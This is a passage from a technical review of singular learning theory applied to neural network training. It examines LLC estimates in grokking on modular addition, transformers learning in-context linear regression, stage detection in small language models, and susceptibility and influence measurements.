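The close agreement before that point may come from the sampler. As the section on linear networks showed, the sampler's pull towards the solution makes directions with low curvature contribute less than they should. A direction with small curvature $c$ contributes only about $n\beta c/\gamma$, so if most directions have low curvature, the LLC estimate is roughly proportional to the Hessian trace. With the settings used here, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=5$, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.08 to contribute half of what it should.

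The size of the estimate also depends heavily on the settings. When Cullen and colleagues varied the pull and the step size on a single trained model, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that exact comparison with theoretical values is difficult and that only estimates made with the same settings can be compared. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also estimates the LLC of a network that learns addition modulo 53. It uses the same pull but sets $n\beta=2$, which raises the curvature threshold from about 0.08 to 1.25.

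Cullen and colleagues also varied the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking by the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% validation accuracy. Higher learning rates made grokking less severe and lowered the peak of the LLC estimate. Cullen and colleagues say they are offering an interpretation, not a derivation of how SGD behaves.

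### The first measurements, and a check against random tables

In October 2023, Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported a similar curve in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project. Their more useful result came from comparing trained networks with the same architecture, some trained on modular addition and others on a random commutative operation. A network can only memorise the answers to the random operation, because they follow no rule except that the order of the two inputs doesn't matter.

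For networks that had learned addition, the estimated coefficient grew almost exactly linearly with $p$. For networks trained on random tables, it grew roughly as $p^2$, and for $p$ up to 25 it matched the number of training examples, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant offset. The quadratic fit got worse at larger $p$, and the paper attributes this to the networks being too small to memorise properly.

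The linear growth is a success for the theory, because Panickssery and Vaintrob had predicted the scaling beforehand. Their theoretical minimum was $4p$ and the measured growth was close to $8p$, whereas they had expected to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. They explained the factor of two only afterwards, by supposing that the network always runs at least two copies of the trigonometric calculation at different frequencies.

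At $p=53$, different runs learned between four and seven frequencies, yet their estimated coefficients stayed within about 10% of one another. If every frequency added its own conditions, a network with seven should have had a much higher coefficient than one with four. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that each frequency has its own valley of nearly perfect solutions, and that a network using several sits where the valleys cross. At a simple crossing, the coefficient is the same as along one valley, as with the crossed valleys of $w_1^2w_2^2$ at the start of the report. They admit that this is too simple, because using several frequencies also lowers the loss.

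The comparison with random tables supports the idea that memorising solutions are more complex than generalising ones, and that the difference grows with $p$. But this evidence about grokking is indirect, because the two kinds of network learned different data, whereas both solutions in a grokking run have to fit the same pairs.

The measurements taken during training are weaker evidence. The checkpoints aren't minima of the loss, and Panickssery and Vaintrob say that estimates from them have no exact theoretical value and are more sensitive to the sampler's settings. A reader commented that the curve didn't show where generalisation began. The coefficient did start to rise more steeply around that point, but falling training loss could explain the change.

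### Wider networks have higher estimates

Cullen and colleagues' formula for the generic LLC, $K(3p-1)/2$, predicts that it grows in proportion to the width $K$ and nearly in proportion to $p$. In their experiments, the final LLC estimates did grow linearly with both. Networks of every width they tested eventually generalised.

They infer that a wide network isn't a narrow one with redundant neurons, because adding neurons that do nothing would leave the LLC unchanged. But by the count above, each idle neuron still adds about $p/2$, so a fixed set of active neurons plus a growing number of idle ones would also give linear growth, with a gentler slope. Telling these cases apart would require trusting the absolute size of the estimates, which their own tests of the sampler show is unreliable.

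Linear growth also counts against defending the order by appealing to a small effective width. If spare neurons added nothing to the LLC and the task fixed the number of active ones, the LLC would stop growing once the network was wide enough. For the defence to work, $K_{\text{eff}}$ would have to grow in proportion to $K$ while staying below a third of it.

The width result means that comparing LLCs across architectures can be misleading. Two networks that both add perfectly can have very different LLCs because one is wider, so a lower LLC doesn't identify a better solution, or even a different one. Different architectures may also learn much the same solution to this task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, multilayer perceptrons and transformers all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder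 theorem, and earlier researchers mistook differences between individual neurons for differences in algorithm. If that is right, the LLC can vary severalfold between networks that share an algorithm.

The estimates don't always depend strongly on network size. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only slightly higher estimates in larger networks, although their largest had more than three times as many parameters as their smallest. They used a different architecture and different sampler settings, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

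Watanabe's formula for a Bayesian learner's expected error, $\lambda/n$, does not justify comparing coefficients across widths here. The formula holds only when there are far more examples than weights that matter, and this task has only 2,809 different examples. With $\lambda=27{,}136$ and $n=1{,}123$, it gives an error of about 24, while a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 0.5 on the same scale.

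### Does free energy predict the time to grok?

If the optimiser decides when a network groks, the theory might still help by measuring how strongly the generalising solution is favoured. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this on modular addition with the same Arrhenius-style rule as on the toy model of superposition:

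$$r\propto e^{\beta_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta F}.$$

Here $r$ is the number of training steps between memorising and grokking, so, despite the label "reaction rate", a large $r$ means a slow transition.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs modulo 53, and 168 of the networks grokked. For each of these, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the two free energies and plotted the logarithm of $r$ against their difference. The fitted line sloped downwards but explained little of the variation.

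He considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis, but it's hard to say what the hypothesis predicts. He defines $\Delta F$ as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, which is positive when free energy falls, but then states that it is negative. Depending on which sign convention the plot uses, a downward slope means that larger drops in free energy go with either faster or slower transitions. With a positive $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, the formula gives an upward slope under both conventions.

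Another problem is that the plot leaves out the 332 networks that didn't grok, some of which might have grokked with more training. Leaving out the slowest cases can distort any relationship with time. On the toy model of superposition, the line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards with a cruder method of detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the toy model test inconclusive.

Even a tight fit would have described only finished runs, as with the toy model. He leaves estimating the barrier between the two solutions to future work.

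One smaller result from the same study affects how far LLC comparisons can be trusted. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 on short intervals. These models are regular, so the LLC should be half the number of parameters, but the estimates were lower, and lowest on the shortest interval. A likely reason is that high powers of a number below 1 are too small for the sampler to detect. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials can agree on an interval, which is impossible because polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

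The other result, reported only in a footnote, comes from a regression task with sine waves. A wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated LLC than a compact model that generalised, so ranking solutions by LLC across architectures would have favoured the network that memorised.

### The same network without a singularity

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies the same squaring network as Cullen and colleagues and also treats it as a Bayesian learner, but uses mean field theory instead of singularities. Physicists use mean field theory for systems with many interacting parts. It treats each part as responding to the average effect of all the others, so one can analyse a single part at a time.

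In this case the parts are neurons. In a suitable limit of many neurons with small outgoing weights, the posterior splits into an independent, identical distribution for each neuron's incoming weights $w$. Minus its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$S(w)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma_w^2}-\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N}\Big\|\sum_\mu \bar t_\mu\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big\|^2.$$

The first term is the prior's penalty for large weights. The second favours neurons whose activity $\phi$ lines up with the remaining errors $\bar t_\mu$ on the training examples. $N$ is the number of neurons, and the two $\sigma$s set the typical size of the weights. The errors depend on what the neurons do on average, so one has to solve for both together. For modular addition, this reduces to an equation in one unknown.

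With little data, $S$ has a single minimum around zero, and every neuron fluctuates there without representing anything specific. As the amount of data grows, new minima appear at weights that match a feature of the task, and some neurons move into them while the rest stay around zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this stage to droplets forming in a vapour. With still more data, all the neurons specialise. Changing the noise or the width can trigger the same transitions. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues calculate analytically where the first transition occurs.

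They derive from the architecture and the task when a Bayesian learner starts using useful features. They don't derive the delay seen in training, because they train the network with added noise until it reaches equilibrium. They also replace sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which, as they acknowledge, removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. In appendices, they check that the feature learning persists with finite datasets.

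In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob, who co-wrote the 2023 measurements, gives modular addition as his other counterexample, using a mean-field analysis that matches this one. He says that no region around a singularity controls the network's free energy. To a first approximation, each neuron draws its weights at random from a fixed distribution, and the outputs are roughly right because the neurons' individual errors average out. Each neuron then adds a fixed amount to the free energy. That amount is an integral over the distribution and needn't be a rational number, whereas a learning coefficient always is.

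A fixed contribution from each neuron makes the total grow linearly with width, as the final LLC estimates did in the width experiment. The generic formula of Cullen and colleagues also gives linear growth, as does a fixed solution with idle neurons, so we can't tell from their result whether a singularity is responsible.

The accounts differ more clearly on what happens as the data increase. For a fixed network near a singularity, the estimate should eventually settle at the learning coefficient. Vaintrob says it doesn't settle even approximately in the regimes people care about, though his post gives no figures. The training experiments of Cullen and colleagues can't show which account is right, because they keep the sampler at $n\beta=30$ throughout. Vaintrob still values the 2023 results, which he now reads as evidence that the estimator tracks how long a description of the learned algorithm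 must be.

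## Transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input

Small transformers trained on linear regression can first learn a method that works for any linear rule, then replace it with one that works only for the rules in their training data. This is the reverse of what happens in modular addition, where networks memorise first and generalise later. Statisticians know the exact form of both regression methods, so we can calculate the loss of each before training anything.

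A transformer is the kind of network used in today's language models. It processes a sequence of items, using components called attention heads to let each position use information from earlier ones. In-context learning is when a transformer learns a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

### Two ways to predict the next output

Each sequence has a hidden rule, or task, which is a vector $\mathbf t$ of eight numbers. The sequence contains 16 pairs $(x_k,y_k)$, where $x_k$ is a random vector and $y_k=\mathbf t\cdot x_k$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.125$. At each position the network receives the earlier pairs and the new $x_k$, and predicts $y_k$. The loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 positions.

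Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed list of $M$ tasks, which had themselves been drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They compared the networks with two methods of estimating $\mathbf t$ from the earlier pairs:

- Ridge regression assumes only that the task came from the Gaussian distribution. Its estimate is $(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ hold the earlier inputs and outputs.
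- The discrete minimum mean squared error method, or dMMSE, uses the list of training tasks. It averages them, giving task $\mathbf t_m$ a weight proportional to $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-\mathbf t_m\cdot x_j)^2\big)$, so tasks that fit the earlier pairs badly hardly count.

For any finite $M$, dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Ridge is the best method for newly drawn tasks, on which dMMSE does badly because it assumes that every task is one of the $M$ training tasks.

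Ridge's squared error starts at about 8 and falls by roughly 1 with each example, because each example fixes one direction of $\mathbf t$. With 128 training tasks, dMMSE usually identifies the right task after about three examples. Averaged over all positions, the estimated loss is about 2.6 for ridge and 1.2 for dMMSE, a gap of 1.4. The gap is about 1.6 with 32 tasks and 1.2 with 362.

### Dividing training into stages at plateaus of the LLC

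In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller version of the problem, with tasks defined by four numbers and eight pairs per sequence. Every sequence had a new task, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise. They also applied their method to a small language model.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* estimates the LLC at 190 checkpoints during training, fits a smooth curve through the estimates and calculates its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A stage ends where the slope is zero or, if it never reaches zero, where it comes closest within a set tolerance. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of time scale and the tolerance. Once somebody has fixed these, a program can find the stages without human judgement. This is the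 basis for the paper's claim that the method doesn't depend on the model or the data.

The regression transformer has two layers and 51,717 parameters. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 new sequences. Five runs with different random seeds went through the same five stages. The table gives the figures for one run.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What changed |
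|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to output about zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

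Early in LR2, the network's predictions improve at the start of each sequence but temporarily get worse towards the end. In LR3 and LR4, the network keeps improving on typical sequences, but its in-context learning gets worse on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance.

The collapse in these two stages affects layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values before each block of computation. Once a scaling weight reaches zero, many of the weights after it have little or no effect on the output, which should lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues used no weight decay, so something other than an explicit penalty drove the scaling weights to zero. They think the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC, but they haven't established this.

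The last boundary is the least certain, because the LLC estimate rises by only 3.56 in LR5, less than the typical standard deviation of 4.2 between repeated estimates with different sampler seeds. The earlier changes are much larger than that. The curvature of the loss would have revealed only one of the four boundaries. Around step 20,000, for example, the curvature began to fall while the LLC estimate was still rising. In modular addition, the two measures had moved together for most of training.

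All these boundaries come from finished runs. One could have predicted the outcome of LR1 from the data without the LLC, since zero is the best guess for a network that ignores the examples.

The loss and the LLC both fall during LR3 and LR4, the kind of change that would count against Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. These stages aren't a clear counterexample, because the hypothesis concerns sudden transitions, the two stages last 280,000 steps, and the checkpoints probably aren't minima of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

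### From ridge to the specialised method

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) returns to fixed lists of tasks, where a transformer can learn either ridge or dMMSE. Panwar and colleagues had reported in 2024 that some transformers first approach ridge and then move away from it.

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters once for each of 24 values of $M$, from one task to an unlimited number. All the runs started from the same weights. Each run used 153.6 million sequences, in 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each.

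They tested each checkpoint on new tasks. As a network moves towards ridge, its loss on new tasks falls. If it then specialises, that loss rises again while its loss on training tasks keeps falling. The network therefore starts to leave ridge at the step where its loss on new tasks is lowest.

| Training tasks $M$ | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 40 or earlier | Goes straight to dMMSE |
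| 16 | 2,570 | Approaches ridge, ends near dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | Same |
| 64 | 9,200 | Same |
| 128 | 14,700 | Same |
| 256 | 29,700 | Approaches ridge, ends between the two |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ends near ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ends near ridge |

Raventós and colleagues had found a similar threshold, which they call the task diversity threshold. It lay at about 2,900 tasks in their learning-curve experiments, but they used a different transformer and noisier data.

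Carroll and colleagues also compared the runs without assuming that ridge and dMMSE were the relevant methods. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction lined up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge. With few tasks, the runs moved straight towards dMMSE, while with more tasks they curved towards ridge first.

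This picture needs some caution because the first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and even a random walk produces curves with turning points when plotted this way. Carroll and colleagues trust the turning points because they coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks. The predictions at positions three to five contribute most to the second direction. At those positions, dMMSE can often identify the task, while ridge still can't determine several components of the task's weight vector.

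Three smaller transformers, with fewer attention heads or narrower layers, behaved in much the same way, though their threshold was slightly lower.

### The explanation by loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain these results with the free energy formula. They assume that longer training acts roughly like more data, and distinguish three cases:

- With few tasks, dMMSE has a much lower loss and also a lower LLC, so the formula always favours it and training should go straight there.
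- With an intermediate number, dMMSE has a lower loss but a higher LLC. The formula favours ridge at first and dMMSE later.
- With many tasks, dMMSE has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC, so the change comes too late for the network to make it during training.

To check this, they calculated the losses of the two ideal methods and found that the gap between them shrinks as $M$ grows. Each trained network's loss was close to that of the method it had ended up with. The LLC is harder to obtain because it is defined for a set of weights, and the ideal methods have none. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated it on the fully trained networks, using those trained on few tasks to represent dMMSE and those trained on many tasks to represent ridge.

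As expected, the estimate for dMMSE started below the ridge value and rose with the number of tasks. It crossed the ridge value at about the smallest number of tasks for which networks approached ridge before specialising. Above 32 tasks it levelled off, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that the trained networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely.

The crossing is the best evidence for their explanation, because the measurement could have refuted it. If dMMSE's LLC had been lower than ridge's at 64 or 128 tasks, the formula would have favoured dMMSE from the start and could not have explained why the transformers first moved towards ridge.

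The location of the crossing is less certain. The networks trained on few tasks represent dMMSE, and the sampler hadn't fully converged on their final checkpoints. If the loss was still rising when sampling stopped, the estimates for these networks are too low and the true crossing lies at a smaller $M$.

LLC estimates made during training only partly fit the explanation. At the smaller values of $M$ that show the detour, the LLC rises sharply around the step where the network starts to leave ridge, as it should if the network is moving to a more complex solution. At the larger values the rise is weaker or absent, possibly because the LLC of every network falls late in training, which hides the rise.

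It's also unclear how closely the networks follow either method. Carroll and colleagues mostly compared behaviour on sequences like those in training, and don't claim the match holds for all inputs. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager dispute that transformers learn this kind of regression at all.

### What was known before the runs

Much of the explanation was available before training, but little of that came from singular learning theory. The two candidate methods and the proof that dMMSE has the lower loss came from ordinary Bayesian statistics. The free energy formula added that a simpler, less accurate solution, if it appears at all, must come first. Nobody could calculate the LLCs in advance, so nobody could use the theory alone to predict the values of $M$ for which a network would approach ridge first. Carroll and colleagues were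 also explaining a known result, since Panwar and colleagues had already observed the detour.

The formula doesn't predict when a network leaves ridge. Carroll and colleagues use it only qualitatively, but their settings allow a rough check if we count each training sequence as one example. With 128 tasks, the network started to leave ridge after about 15 million sequences. Given a loss gap of 1.4, the free energies would cross there only if the LLCs differed by about 1.3 million. That is close to half the network's number of parameters, which is the highest LLC it can have.

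The sampler can't give estimates anywhere near that high. With $n\beta=30$, the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss during the random walk, so the loss would have to rise by more than 40,000, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 8. If the LLCs differed by 100 instead, the free energies would cross at about 430 sequences, before the end of the first training batch.

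The relative timing doesn't fit either. If dMMSE's LLC stays constant above 32 tasks, only the shrinking loss gap can delay the crossing. Going from 32 to 128 tasks reduces the gap from 1.6 to 1.4, which should delay the crossing by 15 to 20%. In the experiments, the step at which networks started to leave ridge rose more than fourfold, from 3,180 to 14,700. Carroll and colleagues were also still increasing the learning rate during these steps, so later steps were larger, and the delay measured by summed learning rate grew about 21-fold.

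### Why some networks stay with ridge

The formula always favours dMMSE eventually, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge. The qualitative explanation would fit any result here, because a network that stays near ridge may not have trained long enough. None of these networks learned dMMSE, so its LLC can't be measured for them.

With 362 tasks and 153.6 million sequences, dMMSE's lower loss reduces the free energy by about 184 million. Its higher LLC can add at most 25 million, even if dMMSE's LLC has the largest possible value and ridge's is zero. Unless the neglected constants are enormous, a Bayesian learner that could represent dMMSE would have switched to it long before the end of training.

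Too little data is therefore not a good explanation, at least if training steps count as data in the way the formula requires. Carroll and colleagues also observe that the network trained on 362 tasks reached its lowest loss on new tasks at step 28,300, well before the end of training. Raventós and colleagues found similar learning curves whether they trained for 500,000 steps or 2 million.

Perhaps the network can't represent dMMSE accurately enough. A list of 362 tasks contains only 2,896 numbers, far fewer than the network's 2.65 million parameters, but the network must also calculate a weight for each task. Smaller transformers have lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part.

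Alternatively, the network may lose the ability to change. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the collapse in LR3 and LR4 makes further development difficult, and the threshold roughly coincides with the general fall in the LLC. They also consider that training may not follow the posterior in this respect, but reach no firm conclusion.

The loss-complexity trade-off doesn't explain grokking either, because it only explains moves that raise the LLC. Carroll and colleagues say the Bayesian framework could describe other moves through the lower-order terms of the free energy, which they leave out of their own explanation.

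### Explanations based on gradient descent

Mainali and Teixeira (2025) derived the stages from the equations of training instead of the posterior, by working out exactly how SGD trains a simplified linear transformer on regression. Their model learns in stages because the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as in the deep linear networks. Hoogland and colleagues used inputs with equal variance in every direction, so their stages must have another cause.

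*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in architecture can greatly affect how in-context learning develops. An attention head has key weights and query weights, which together determine how much each position draws on each of the others. In linear attention only their product affects the output, so one can train the product as a single matrix or train the two sets separately. In-context learning arrives abruptly with a single matrix, whereas with separate weights the network improves progressively, performing regression on a growing number of principal components of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues derive the course of training directly from gradient descent, without using the LLC.

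*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation of why in-context learning fades. In their setup, it is eventually replaced by a hybrid strategy that relies partly on the examples and partly on information stored in the weights. In-context learning can't emerge quickly by itself, and appears only because the hybrid is slowly developing at the same time. The two strategies help each other early on and compete later. Carroll and colleagues' explanation treats ridge and dMMSE as separate solutions, each with its own loss and LLC, and doesn't allow for one helping the network reach the other. Singh and colleagues used a small mathematical model of these interactions to find a setup in which in-context learning emerges and then persists.

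## Small language models and gridworld agents, followed through training

Researchers could write down the competing methods for linear regression before training began, but nobody can do that for English text. To apply singular learning theory to a language model, researchers instead train a small one, estimate its LLC during training, and then look for what changed inside the model when the estimate changed.

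### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The model has attention layers but not the feed-forward layers that usually sit between them. The researchers divided training into stages at plateaus of the LLC estimate, as they did with the regression transformer, and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour or structure during each stage.

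| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and earlier text becomes more useful |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |

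The heads that form in LM3 and LM4 work together to copy earlier text. A previous-token head in the first layer labels each position with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer attends to a position labelled with the current token and predicts the token there. If "Prior Art" has occurred once, the model can predict "Art" when "Prior" next appears.

Hoogland and colleagues report a fall in the LLC estimate only in stage LM3, and suggest that it may be related to interactions between heads. As with grokking, the trade-off between loss and complexity can't explain a fall in the LLC.

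The order of the stages was partly expected. Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022 that fully trained models with no attention layers learn word-pair statistics, and that models with one layer also learn patterns that skip over tokens. The two-layer model passes through similar strategies within one training run. Hoogland and colleagues located the stage boundaries from the LLC curve without using this knowledge, but they needed it to interpret the stages. Anyone who tries enough measurements will probably find something that changed in each stage, though this isn't guaranteed, since Hoogland and colleagues found nothing in LM5.

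Hoogland and colleagues did find one measurement that changed early. The heads that later formed the copying circuit began to read each other's outputs during LM2, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. In principle this could serve as a warning, but they knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit. They leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

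### The LLC of a single attention head

An LLC for the whole network doesn't show where in the network a change happened. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate LLC for each of the model's 16 heads by letting the sampler move only that head's weights. Each estimate measures how precisely the head's weights must be set, given the rest of the network.

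These values don't add up to the LLC of the network. With the loss $(w_1+w_2)^2$, each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2. With $w_1^2w_2^2$ at the origin, fixing either weight at zero means the other has no effect on the loss, so the separate coefficients are 0, while the coefficient of the pair is 1/2.

Wang and colleagues followed the 16 estimates through training and used a standard clustering algorithm to group curves of similar shape. These groups matched their classification of the heads by behaviour, as previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, or "multigram" heads, which mostly memorise common token sequences. In the second layer, the heads with the highest final estimates had memorised the most sequences, while heads with low estimates followed simple rules such as copying or matching brackets.

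Wang and colleagues could also change the data used to measure the loss. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on the usual text, and heads that memorise phrases uncommon in code to have lower ones. Both expectations were right. The model's two induction heads had nearly the same estimate on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code, so they inferred that it specialised in patterns typical of code. When they switched off each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters.

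Wang and colleagues suspected that in the puzzling stage LM3, the model was replacing knowledge of simple sequences with something that needed both layers. To test this, they measured the loss on text probabilities from a one-layer transformer, which knows only the simpler patterns. The resulting LLC estimates stayed close to the usual ones early in training, but around LM3 they began to fall relative to them in every head. Some of the largest falls were in first-layer multigram heads, which still mattered for predicting sequences at the end of training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of a circuit in which heads in both layers work together to predict longer sequences. This is a plausible account of what happened in LM3, but they did not calculate why the total LLC fell.

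As with other transformers, the researchers can't check the absolute values of the estimates, but they have reason to believe the estimates rank the heads correctly. They settled their expectations about code before taking the measurements, which makes those expectations better evidence than a match found afterwards. However, the expectations concern the roles of heads in a network that already exists.

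### How a head responds to a change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace the comparison of two datasets with a derivative. Suppose a small fraction $h$ of the training distribution is swapped for other data, such as legal text. The posterior shifts slightly, and so does the posterior average of any quantity $\phi$ that depends on the weights. The susceptibility is the rate of that change:

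$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Baker and colleagues take $\phi$ to be the rise in loss when only one head's weights move, which makes the susceptibility a kind of rate of change of that head's LLC. Differentiating the posterior gives the covariance on the right, which involves only the original posterior, so they can sample around a trained network without retraining it on the mixture.

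Suppose that a model has a single weight $w$, and that its loss is $aw^2$ on the old data and $a'w^2$ on the new. The susceptibility is then $-(a'-a)/\big(2a(n\beta)^2\big)$, which is negative when $a' > a$, meaning that the new data constrain the weight more tightly. If the change in loss $\Delta L$ is instead proportional to $w$, the minimum moves but the covariance is zero, and so is the susceptibility. In this simple case, the susceptibility detects a change in the curvature of the loss but not a shift in its minimum.

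The new data can be as small as one token in its context. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, then read a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token. In that case, changes to the head that hurt the model overall tend to hurt this prediction too. They read a positive value as a sign that the head hinders the prediction, perhaps by favouring another continuation. In their 3-million-parameter model, some heads had higher values on repeated phrases, which suggests that these heads suppress copying.

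They computed the susceptibilities of each head for 20,000 tokens from every dataset and applied principal component analysis to each layer. The components separated the induction heads from the multigram heads without anyone labelling the heads first. The separation is subtle, because a single component accounts for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The heads in each layer therefore respond to tokens in almost the same pattern, apart from sign. The susceptibilities had very little correlation with the loss on each token or with the damage from removing a head, so they don't just duplicate those simpler measurements.

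*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows susceptibilities through training by mapping tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities lie close together. Over successive checkpoints, a group of spacing tokens grows into a separate "fin". The fin does not appear in a plot of the first three principal components, because the differences that separate it lie in the fourth component and beyond. The maps are useful for finding structure that nobody had thought to look for, but the method of drawing them affects which structure they show.

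### Choosing data for a physics task

Susceptibilities led to a successful prediction about training in a study of physical data. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty sites. Every training grid percolated, meaning a connected cluster of occupied sites stretched from bottom to top. The grids came from distributions with densities between 0.35 and 0.6. The density is the chance that each site is occupied before non-percolating grids are discarded.

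The model generates a grid one site at a time. Most sites don't affect whether the grid percolates, but they dominate the loss. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the contribution of critical sites, which must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the sites already filled in. The susceptibility from critical sites was positive at every density and largest at low densities. They took this to mean that low-density grids are better for learning to percolate.

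They then retrained the model on mixtures weighted towards low or high densities. As predicted, it learned to generate tall clusters more quickly when the mixture was weighted towards low densities, and more slowly when it was weighted towards high ones. The overall susceptibility, which includes every site, would not have suggested this. The loss and the size of its gradient didn't predict the result as cleanly, although one comparison of gradients showed a somewhat similar pattern.

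There may be a simpler explanation. At low density, a spanning cluster is likely to be thin, so more of its sites should be critical and the model should get more practice at the relevant decision from each grid. Someone who understood percolation might have guessed the answer, but Hitchcock and colleagues obtained a prediction from measurements on one run and tested it on others.

Their other experiment was closer to the studies of language models. A transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles, and the perturbation gave more weight to states with strong collision forces. The susceptibility of the attention heads switched from positive to negative just as the error on colliding particles fell rapidly, so it gave no advance warning of the new ability. The susceptibility of the full network stayed flat, so detecting the change required knowing that collisions would depend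 on the attention heads. Hitchcock and colleagues didn't systematically test how much the results depend on the sampler's settings.

### When a training example changes from helpful to harmful

Influence functions estimate how giving more weight to one training example would change the loss on another. The classical version assumes a single best parameter setting, with the loss curving upward in every direction around it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian version, which is minus the covariance of the two examples' losses under the posterior. This is a susceptibility in which the perturbation is the weight of one example. A negative value means that giving the first example more weight lowers the loss on the second.

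They derive what should happen at a transition by supposing that the posterior is split between an old solution $U$ and a new one $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance of the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ is then the average covariance within the two solutions plus

$$\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}),$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ under $U$. This extra term is largest when the posterior is evenly split and disappears when either solution holds everything. Suppose that moving to the new solution lowers one example's loss by 0.8 and raises the other's by 0.2, and that the covariance within each solution is 0.01. The total covariance goes from 0.01 to −0.03 at the midpoint and back to 0.01. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that influence can change sign during training and can peak at transitions, most strongly for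 the examples on which the two solutions disagree most.

The test used a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual animals from each other. The dog example helped it learn about sparrows while it was learning the first distinction, but was harmful when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. The influence curves peaked when the network began to learn a new level of the hierarchy.

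Lee and colleagues checked these measurements by removing an example and training again, and the changes in loss followed a similar pattern. They also removed examples only during short periods of training, and found that removing an example had the greatest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

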